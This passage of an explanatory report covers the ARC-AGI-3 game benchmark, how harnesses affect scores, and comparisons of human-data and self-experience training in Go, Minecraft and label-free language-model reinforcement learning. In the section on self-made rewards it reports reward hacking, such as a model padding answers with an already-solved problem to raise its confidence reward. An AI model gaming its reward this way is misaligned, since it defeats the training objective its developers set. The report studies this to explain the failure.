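Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press one of five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell, though many games allow only some of these. The grid changes only in response to the player's actions, sometimes with a short animation. No text explains the rules or the objective, and the designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide, or that some objects pursue goals.

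*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the games, in which players have to discover the goals and rules for themselves. In tu93, the player crosses a maze to a goal tile and disarms turrets on the way. In g50t, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan each run so that the ghosts hold switches open.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that shows how the game responds, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private, for testing commercial models through their developers' online interfaces, and another 55 fully private, for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

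To calibrate the difficulty, the foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level without having seen the game before. So the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

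The foundation also checked that players were unlikely to win by luck. It generally accepted a level only if a random player would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, the chance of winning five levels in a row, with one attempt at each, is at most 1 in 10²⁰, so blind search fails, as it did with the lock that needed 20 correct choices. The foundation accepts a higher rate for the first level of a game called ls20, which a random player wins once in 355 attempts, because that level is a tutorial.

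### How the foundation scores a game

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the level earns

S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

The typical person is the tester with the median number of actions among those who completed that level. If that person needed 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns (10/100)², or 1%. Thinking and running code don't count as actions, but every experiment in the game does, so an agent loses points if it tries things at random before it has an idea of the goal. In official tests of commercial models, the foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, which would be 50 in this example.

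Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level contributes 1/21 of the score and the last contributes 6/21. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed, and the total score is the average over all games. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, an agent could score 0.5% by matching people on the tutorial level of about six games and completing nothing else.

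### From 0.5% to 100%

A score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and executes its actions. The foundation's official harness gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The leading models in March 2026 scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games with this harness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Two later models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

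In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% with the official harness. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI then objected that the harness had limited its model's performance. The Decoder reported that the foundation replied that official scores use the same setup for every developer to keep comparisons fair.

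By September the foundation was reporting scores from two setups. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for that model, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December for three newer models.

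| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December report) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December report) | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December report) | 70.3% | 100% |

The provider-adapter figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's own table, *Results*, which doesn't list the harness. The table also lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon. Both match the provider-adapter scores in Faisal's article, so the Fable 5.2 figure is probably a provider-adapter score too. The table has no separate column for standard scores, so the 81.2%, 70.3% and 49.8% depend on Faisal's account.

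Both the model and the harness had a large effect on scores. The best score with the foundation's standard setup rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in nine months, and a change of harness cannot explain that rise. But the provider adapter can raise the same model's score by 30 points or more. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it was not winning by trying everything.

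### Why keeping the reasoning mattered so much

Before each move, a reasoning model writes out reasoning that the user doesn't see. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch each time.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 frames. Many games take far longer. Even in one of the shortest games that Fox and colleagues' agents regularly completed, a successful run took around 160 actions. By the second or third level, the conversation might no longer include the end of the first, which was the model's only example of a win.

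OpenAI ran the public games again with the reasoning retained and older material summarised instead of deleted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and because it changed both settings together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. However, the foundation's later tests of GPT-6 Astra support the main conclusion. At "high" reasoning effort, the model scored 54.8% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. Raising the effort from medium to the maximum increased its standard score from 38.6% to 62.7%, but its provider-adapter score stayed between 98.4% and 99.9%. More thinking before each move seems to have made up for some of the reasoning that the standard harness discarded.

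A model whose earlier reasoning has been deleted could work everything out again from a full record of the game, but it would have to do so before every move and might settle on a different theory each time. If frames are deleted from the record, the model can't recover the evidence in them by reasoning.

Fox and colleagues tried a different remedy, a harness that logs every observation and action to a file the model can search with code. They compared it with an ordinary coding agent that had the same tools and could save its own notes, but had no automatic log. On the public games, with at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. The average gain across three models was 18 percentage points.

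A complete log was of little use to an agent that could only read it. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% this way, about the same as the agent that had every tool but no log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. When the researchers cut the amount of text the model could take in at once to about a quarter, the agent with the log did no worse, but the agent without it scored lower. Wiping the agents' own notes after every turn also had almost no effect on the agent with the log.

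The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In two puzzles where the board shows nearly everything, it did well with or without the log.

In the foundation's early tests, a custom harness from the same group at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that harnesses built by people who have seen some of the games may not help with new ones. This objection seems to apply less to a full log, because Fox and colleagues' prompt is only about 30 lines long and the log also helped in NetHack, a long dungeon game outside the benchmark. Over five attempts at NetHack, GPT-5.6's average best score was 24.5% with the log and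 13.5% without it.

### Where earlier models went wrong

ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing public games, along with the models' reasoning. AI tools compared each run with a correct strategy written by the staff, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how it served the game's objective. In cd82, the player rotates a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the top-left corner. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by step 4, and at step 6 it identified another that poured or dipped paint. Although it had found most of the mechanics, it never connected them with the pattern in the corner, and it scored 0%.

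Knowledge of other games also misled the models. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout, and cd82 for a sand simulation or a colour-filling puzzle. In other runs, models mistook games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong. They saw a resemblance in one part of the screen, assumed the whole game worked the same way, and then spent their actions testing moves that made sense only under that assumption.

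An early win could reinforce a mistake. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but the model inferred from its earlier mistake that it had to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a theory too early, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories and often described the right one without acting on it. In the game ar25, where two objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then returned to theories that the game was Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

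Some of this confusion probably came from the harness. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has trouble sticking to a theory or remembering why it rejected one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games with the official harness, but 41.2% on the public games with Fox and colleagues' log. The public games are easier, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that the model could do much more than the replays showed. The replays also came from a special test mode that asked the model to explain itself, because it didn't reveal its reasoning in the scored runs.

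### How successful systems work out the goal

Later systems turn their observations into predictive rules. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra, worked out equations for reflections, and solved five games that no earlier model had solved. A rule such as "the second block moves left whenever the first moves right" is far shorter than 42 frames, so it is also easier to retain in a harness that keeps only notes.

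Some harnesses require the rules to be a working program. Fox and colleagues describe one called Schema, in which the model does the following:

1. It writes a function that takes a board and an action and predicts the next board.
2. It runs this function on the moves it has already made and compares the predictions with what happened.
3. It corrects the function wherever they differ.
4. It searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that leads to the state it wants, and then makes those moves in the game.

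The second and third steps use no actions because they only reuse old observations. Fox and colleagues' agents often did the same without being told to build a model. On the seventh level of one game, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a script to replay every recorded action through its own simulator, found where the simulated boards differed from the recorded ones, and revised a rule. In the game m0r0, GPT-5.5 coded the movement of both blocks and searched over their joint positions, finding routes of more than 50 moves.

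This kind of check could have caught some of the earlier mistakes. If Opus 4.7 had coded its theory that clicking teleports the character, any click that did something else would have shown up as a wrong prediction. But if the theory fit every move of the first level, replaying those moves would not have revealed the error. The agent would have needed an experiment whose result would differ between the wrong theory and the correct one.

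*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs such experiments in short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files that remain available after the model's working text fills up. The list of rejected hypotheses addresses the problem of GPT-5.5 repeatedly returning to Tetris. The system used an openly available language model on a single graphics card with no internet access, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design and training choices, so it isn't clear how much the notes contributed.

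ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results that developers report for the public games. One system, Retrodict, scored 99.9%. It requires a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent may act on it. Two other systems that build and test a program that simulates the game scored 99.0% and 100%. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness with memory and code tools, scored 5.2% in May. The entries come from different months and the leaderboard doesn't list the models used, so the models may explain as much of the gap as the methods do.

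All these checks test an agent's model of the mechanics more thoroughly than its idea of the goal, because every action gives it an example of how the board changes, but only completing a level gives it an example of winning. An agent that has taken 200 actions and completed two levels has 200 examples of how the board changes and two of winning.

An agent can also learn about the goal from boards that did not end a level. Suppose the first level ended when a block reached a red square at the right-hand edge. The goal could be to reach the red square or to reach the edge. If the red square is on the left in the next level, the agent can test this by moving the block to the right-hand edge. If the level continues, reaching the edge was not the goal. This works only if the agent has thought of both possible goals and remembers the result. In the first level, the agent has not yet seen a win,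 so it has to guess the goal from how the board looks. In cd82, for instance, it has to guess that it should copy a pattern in the corner.

### Does this count as unaided discovery?

The first objection is that the prompt gives the model a goal: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model then has its final criterion and must find out what satisfies it, like Bostrom's agent with the envelope. Without this prompt, a model would have no reason to complete a level rather than paint the container a colour it had not tried before.

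The game also signals success. OpenAI explains that the model never receives its score but does receive its current level number, so a rise from 1 to 2 works like a reward. The model already associates reaching level 2 with success, so it doesn't have to work out which of its inputs is the reward or whether a higher value is better or worse. Those were the hardest parts of learning from unlabelled feedback. People also designed the tutorial levels to show newcomers how each game works. These levels are not demonstrations, because nobody plays them for the model, but they are designed to teach, unlike a kitchen or a street.

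The models start with what they learned about games from human text. ARC-AGI-3 contains no words or familiar symbols, but the models' mistaken references to Breakout and Tetris show that they draw on this knowledge even where it doesn't apply.

Some models may also have trained on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation warned that developers could train on large numbers of artificial games resembling ARC-AGI-3, and it made the hidden games unlike the public ones partly for this reason. This prevents models from memorising solutions, but they could still learn what kinds of goal the designers tend to choose.

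Nobody tells the model what counts as winning, which differs from game to game. In the official tests, it gets no demonstrations, labels or task description. The level number changes only after the model achieves the goal. Random play almost never gets that far, so the model usually needs a good idea of the goal before it receives any confirmation.

The human testers had similar help. They received no instructions for the games, but they knew they were there to solve them and earned an extra $5 for each one they completed. They also saw the tutorial levels and had a lifetime of experience with objects and, in many cases, games. Most people would still say that a tester who works out the point of an unfamiliar game has discovered it, so similar help should not disqualify the models.

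The second case is convincing evidence that a pretrained model can identify a hidden goal in a new environment if it has information that a goal exists and can detect when it has reached it. It doesn't show that a model would choose a goal where none exists, or that it could recognise success without a signal it can already interpret. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. The score combines exploring, modelling, finding the goal and planning, so it doesn't separately measure how well a model finds the goal. Giving a second group of agents the same games with the objective stated would help to separate these abilities.

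The results provide even less evidence about agents without pretraining. The closest evidence within the benchmark comes from a preview competition in the summer of 2025, which used three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a four-layer image network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58%, while the runner-up, which built a map of the states it had seen, scored 6.71%. Both searched for a win by exploring as widely as they could, so neither had to work out the goal before reaching it.

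## Compared with training on demonstrations and labels

A better way to judge what human data contributes is to compare pairs of systems that learned the same task, one with human data and one without. What the designers supplied also matters, because a system that never sees a human example may still start with a complete specification of its objective.

### Go with and without human games

The cleanest comparison is in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), in which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two neural networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves in a large collection of games between amateurs. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

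AlphaGo Zero's network receives a position and produces a probability p for every move, along with an estimate v, from −1 to 1, of who will win. It improves in a loop:

1. In each position, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network. It turns the number of times the search tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours stronger moves than p does.
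2. It picks its moves according to π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. It adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, by reducing

(z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c·‖θ‖²

The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 60% of its simulations on it. Training moves the network's probability towards 60%, and the next search starts from this better guess. The other network had a fixed target, the move a person had played.

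The network trained on human games predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games. AlphaGo Zero predicted 49.0% after three days of training, and a version of it with about twice as many layers predicted 51.3% after 40 days. But AlphaGo Zero played better, and it had overtaken the human-trained network within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but the errors in their table (0.207 for that network and 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero) imply the opposite.

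Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that, after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger opponent, by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm and network design, but it began by learning from human games and also used features that people had designed. This second result is harder to interpret because the programs differed in more than whether they first learned from human games.

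Self-play needed far more games than any person could play. The three-day run used 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of computation per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about 12 years of computation, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once.

AlphaGo Zero received the rules, the list of legal moves and the scoring system, which defined its objective. Its designers also built in the board's grid structure and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. It discovered strategy, including corner sequences that professionals use and others that were new. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners, only late in training.

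Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well. Every game has a winner, so even random play produces useful feedback, and an agent that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. The rules also provide a perfect simulator.

### Minecraft with and without human play

Minecraft, a video game set in a large world made of blocks, has none of these advantages. Researchers often test agents on finding a diamond, because the player must first make a series of tools. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

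In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's actions from video. The model can use later frames as well as earlier ones, so its task is easier than choosing what to do next. If a block disappears in the next frame, for example, the player was probably hitting it. The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to imitate the players in those videos.

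The policy learned to chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with the contractors' 5.44. After further training to imitate players in the early part of the game, it could make stone tools. It made diamond tools only after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which needs a reward.

DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), used no human play. Like Plan2Explore, it trains its policy inside a world model that it learns from its own experience. In Minecraft, it received a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of 12 milestones in an episode, plus small rewards and penalties for changes in its health. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), lists the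 milestones, which range from obtaining a log and a plank to obtaining an iron pickaxe and a diamond.

All ten DreamerV3 agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. None of the other algorithms in the comparison found any. Even by the end of training, though, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

DreamerV3 discovered how to obtain each item, but the milestones gave it a good deal of human knowledge about which items were worth obtaining. Suppose an agent that has mastered one milestone reaches the next by chance in one attempt out of 100. If each milestone brings a reward, the agent needs about 1,200 attempts to master all 12. If only the diamond brings a reward, the agent has to reach all 12 by chance in a single attempt, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁴.

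DreamerV3 appears to have been far cheaper to train than VPT. It used one graphics processor (GPU) for nine days, while VPT used 720 for nine days in its main imitation stage alone. Gizmodo reports that VPT cost about $160,000 in total, mostly to pay contractors. That would leave at most about 50 cents for each of the 155,520 GPU-hours in the imitation stage, so the total probably leaves out much of the computing.

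But the two agents used different controls. VPT played with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. To collect one log, a player has to attack a tree for 60 consecutive actions, and Baker and colleagues put the probability of doing this by chance at (½)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. DreamerV3's designers made blocks break faster, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random could not learn to hold a button down for hundreds of steps. They also let DreamerV3 craft each item with a single command instead of dragging objects around a menu. The comparison therefore doesn't show that exploration can replace human play, because the designers had removed some of the difficulties that VPT overcame by watching people play.

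### Learning from recordings and imagined practice

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, combined the two approaches. Their agent, Dreamer 4, used an ordinary mouse and keyboard but never played the real game during training. It learned in three stages from 2,541 hours of contractors' recordings:

1. It trained a world model to predict how the video would continue after each action.
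2. It learned to imitate the players, and to predict rewards for 20 tasks from the events in the recordings.
3. It practised inside the world model, where it could try actions that no player had taken and learn from the predicted rewards.

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour test games, or about seven games, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 1.4%. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent that also learned from the recordings but started from Gemma 3, a pretrained model for images and text. Imagined practice improved on imitation most for the hardest items. VPT without its reinforcement learning stage mostly got no further than sticks.

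| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | About 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with recorded actions | None | 2,541 hours with recorded actions |
| Agent's own play | Only in the final stage | About 1,400 hours | None during training |
| Rewards | Only in the final stage | 12 milestones | 20 tasks marked in the recordings |
| Hardware | 720 GPUs for nine days, for imitation alone | One GPU for nine days | 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips |
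| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Result | Diamond tools | Diamonds in 0.4% of half-hour episodes | Diamonds in 0.7% of one-hour episodes |

Hafner and colleagues state that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, counting 270,000 hours of video for VPT. Baker and colleagues collected that much video but trained VPT on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28.

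Dreamer 4 learned mostly from video alone and needed few recordings that included the players' actions. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, its world model achieved 85% or 100% of the improvement that the full set of actions produced, depending on the measure of image quality. When the actions came only from Minecraft's ordinary world, the model still achieved 76% to 80% of that improvement in two other worlds with different blocks and scenery, which it had seen only in video without actions.

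An agent might be able to produce those 100 hours itself by pressing keys and watching the results. Baker and colleagues considered an earlier method that uses the agent's own play to train the model that labels the videos. They chose contractors instead because an agent that explores badly won't reach the situations it needs to label. For example, an agent that never finds iron can't learn to recognise the actions of someone smelting it.

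*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in many 3D games. It can improve in a new world using only its own experience, with no new demonstrations. It can also do this in photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, creates. But Google's Gemini models set its tasks and score its attempts, so its standard of success comes from models that learned from human data.

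### Language models that reward themselves

A language model can practise mathematics much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go, if something can check its answers. The usual method samples several answers to a problem, gives a reward of 1 to those that match the known solution and 0 to the rest, and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. People have to supply those solutions, but since 2025 researchers have tested several rewards that don't need them.

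*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaces the known solution with the model's most common answer. The rationale, as *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, is that an answer is more likely to be correct when many independent attempts agree on it. In one common evaluation, the model trains on the exam questions without the answers and then takes the exam.

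Suppose there are only two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer among 15 attempts will be right 79% of the time, so training usually makes the right answer more likely. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, the majority answer will be right 21% of the time, and training usually makes the wrong answer more likely.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses the model's confidence instead of a vote. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Intuitor's reward is the average, over all the words in an answer, of

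KL(U ‖ p) = Σ u·ln(u/p)

Here p is the model's probability for each possible word, and u is the probability each word would have if all were equally likely. With two possible words, the reward is 0 if the model gives each a probability of 50%, 0.51 if it gives one 90%, and 1.61 if it gives one 99%. The reward doesn't depend on whether the favoured word is right.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) also removes the questions. A pretrained model writes short programs and turns them into puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. It then tries to solve the puzzles, and running the code shows whether it has succeeded. The model also gets a reward for setting puzzles, which encourages it to set ones that are hard but possible. This reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that solve the puzzle, or 0 if no attempt does. For example, the model gets 0.75 for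 a puzzle it solves a quarter of the time and 0 for one it always solves.

Of these three methods, *Absolute Zero* is the closest to AlphaGo Zero, because the model can't change the result of running a program, just as a Go player can't change the rules. The rewards in the other two methods depend entirely on what the model already tends to produce.

### Gains without labels

In early experiments, Intuitor matched training with known solutions on mathematics, and did better when the trained model was tested on writing code. The *Absolute Zero* model outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected.

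It is less clear what the models learned from these rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. Its score on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points with rewards based on correct solutions, 27.1 with rewards based on majority votes, and 21.4 with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so much of the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Such rewards often failed to help models from other families.

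A gain may also reflect contamination, where the model saw the test questions during pretraining. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites evidence for both explanations, and work suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do unless it explores more broadly. It describes when label-free training works as an open question. A convincing test would therefore need several families of models, questions written after their training ended, and a comparison with random rewards.

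### Why self-made rewards collapse

A reward for agreement is easy to exploit. Suppose a model gives possible answers to a question with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. With many samples, the most common answer wins the vote, so the average reward is

max(p₁, p₂, …)

This reaches its highest value, 1, when the model always gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct. A model that answered "0" to every question would receive the maximum reward. Once all its answers agreed, they would all receive the same reward, so training would have no basis for preferring a different answer.

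In practice, models often improve for a while and then collapse. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), earlier theories treated each problem separately and concluded that training pushes the model towards its initial majority answer on each one. The paper also accounts for how training on one problem changes the network that answers all the others, so a shift that earns rewards on some problems can spread to problems where a different answer was more common. Collapse stopped when the researchers removed the component that the problems shared, and returned when they restored it.

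Collapse also got worse with more training problems. This weakens one of the main reasons to train without labels, which is that unlabelled problems are plentiful.

Models can exploit confidence rewards in a different way. In Intuitor experiments that used a fixed copy of the model to measure confidence, the model in training learned to add a second problem, which it had already solved, to the end of its answer. The easy extra text raised its average confidence. Measuring confidence with the current model instead prevented this exploit.

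Researchers have tried to correct these rewards in several ways. *Dual Consensus* (2026) adds a second round of sampling to look for alternatives in case the first vote was wrong. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes another method, Evol-RL, that rewards answers for differing in meaning, because models trained on majority votes tend to produce less varied solutions. It criticises all such methods for basing the reward only on the model's own output, and proposes computing it with a second model instead. But a second model may share the first one's mistakes, especially if both learned from similar text.

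A few true solutions can also help a lot. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) combines majority votes with true solutions, or labels, for selected problems, and finds that labels do most to prevent collapse on problems where the vote is wrong. If the vote is wrong on 300 of 1,000 problems, labelling those 300 would correct all the errors, while labelling 300 at random would correct only about 90. In most of the models tested, one version of this approach did about as well as training with labels for every problem. However, the best selection rule in the experiments used the true solutions to decide which problems needed labels, so in practice a developer would have to estimate where the vote is likely to be wrong.

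In these methods, people choose correct answers as the aim, and the model substitutes a signal it can measure, agreement or confidence. It does not work out what a new environment rewards. The substitute works as long as it correlates with correctness, but training itself can break that correlation.

### Outcomes in place of rewards

An agent that browses websites or does household chores often gets neither a reward nor a clear answer to vote on, but it can always see what happens after it acts. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) uses those outcomes as training data. It starts with expert demonstrations, which contain only the actions that worked. At each point in a demonstration, a language model proposes other actions, carries them out and records the results.

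Suppose an expert books a flight by typing the date in a particular format. The agent tries a different format and gets an error message. It can use this experience in two ways:

- It learns to predict the result of each action, so it picks up how the website works before it learns to imitate the expert.
- It compares its results with the expert's and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation together with that action.

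Across eight environments, both methods generally did better than imitation alone, including on tasks unlike those in the demonstrations. Where a reward was available, they also gave the agent a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

Although there is no reward, the objective still comes from curated data, because the expert's choices determine which outcomes count as better. The agent's own experience replaces some of the examples experts would otherwise have to provide, particularly those of mistakes.

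### The case for learning from experience

Two new companies are betting that agents should learn mainly from their own experience. One is Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, founded in London after leaving Google DeepMind. It raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and is committed to building superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). In June, it chose Google's cloud service to supply the computing for its "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

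Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they say they want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Sutton regards large language models as roughly a quarter of intelligence. Both consider synthetic data, which comes from simulators or other models instead of the world, "a big mistake".

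Silver and Sutton wrote a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they argue that developers will run out of good human data and that some discoveries lie beyond what anyone has written down. An agent that acts in the world can keep producing new data, which can change as the agent improves. Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurable effects, such as a person's heart rate or test results, adjusted by user feedback.

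AlphaGo Zero supports the claim that imitation can limit performance. Its counterpart trained on human games became better at predicting people's moves but was not the stronger player. This is an argument against relying only on human data, not against starting with it. Developers of today's leading language models also go beyond imitation by using reinforcement learning after pretraining.

Javed and Sutton add the "big world hypothesis", which is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can store only an approximation of it and has to keep updating that approximation. For example, a robot that learned the layout of a kitchen will make mistakes after the owners rearrange it. This is a good reason to let an agent keep learning after its release, but it doesn't show that the agent should begin without human knowledge, because an approximation learned from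 books or videos could be updated in the same way.

Neither company's approach removes the need for an objective, which in Kahn's description of reinforcement learning comes from the person training the model.

### The case for starting with human data

Baker and colleagues found that, with ordinary controls, agents could learn some tasks by reinforcement learning only if they had first watched people. The agent doesn't need to copy people well, but it must sometimes produce the right behaviour for rewards to strengthen it. VPT's imitation policy made few crafting tables, but it made enough for later rewards to have this effect.

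Likewise, a language model that produced random letters would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so rewarding correct answers would teach it almost nothing. Even *Absolute Zero*, which uses no human-written problems for its reinforcement learning, begins with a pretrained model that can already write programs.

Supporters of learning from experience can argue that better exploration would reduce this advantage. DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft when other algorithms with the same rewards and simplified controls did not, and most of its performance came from learning to reconstruct its observations, which requires no human labels. But its designers chose which milestones to reward and adjusted the controls, which shortened the search. The Minecraft evidence therefore favours human data when success requires a long series of precise actions without intermediate rewards. Experience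 has the advantage in Go because each game gives accurate feedback and a computer can play millions of games.

The disagreement is partly about which approach is practical. A mathematical guarantee that an agent will eventually explore everything doesn't help much if exploring would take too long, and people can't demonstrate a task that nobody knows how to do. Physical robots are difficult for both approaches, because real practice risks irreversible mistakes and videos of people don't include the robot's own movements.

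### Combining human data and experience

Most of the strongest systems in these comparisons combine human data with learning from their own experience, but they use the human data for different purposes. VPT used it to train a first policy that reinforcement learning could improve. Dreamer 4 also used it to build a world model in which the agent could practise safely. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, learned briefly from human proofs and then, according to The Decoder, generated over 100 million more proof steps through its own exploration. *When Self-Belief Misleads* uses human labels to correct errors in a reward that the model otherwise generates itself.

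Designers of such hybrids must decide how far the agent may depart from the people it learned from. Dreamer 4's training includes a penalty for moving away from its imitation policy:

β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the imitation policy, and β, which was set to 0.3, controls the strength of the penalty. If β is very large, the agent can do little except imitate. If β is zero, the agent can find better strategies, but it may also find actions that earn a high reward only because the world model mispredicts their results. People rarely took such actions, so the recordings contain little evidence to correct these errors.

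A hybrid can also inherit errors from both sources. Human data may lead the agent to ignore strategies that people never tried, and a poor reward may later undo good habits it learned from people. Even so, when demonstrations already exist and an accurate reward is available for later practice, combining them usually makes more sense than using only one.

The table compares these approaches with the built-in drives discussed earlier.

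| Approach | Main cost | Performance ceiling | Coverage | Ease of steering | Typical failure |
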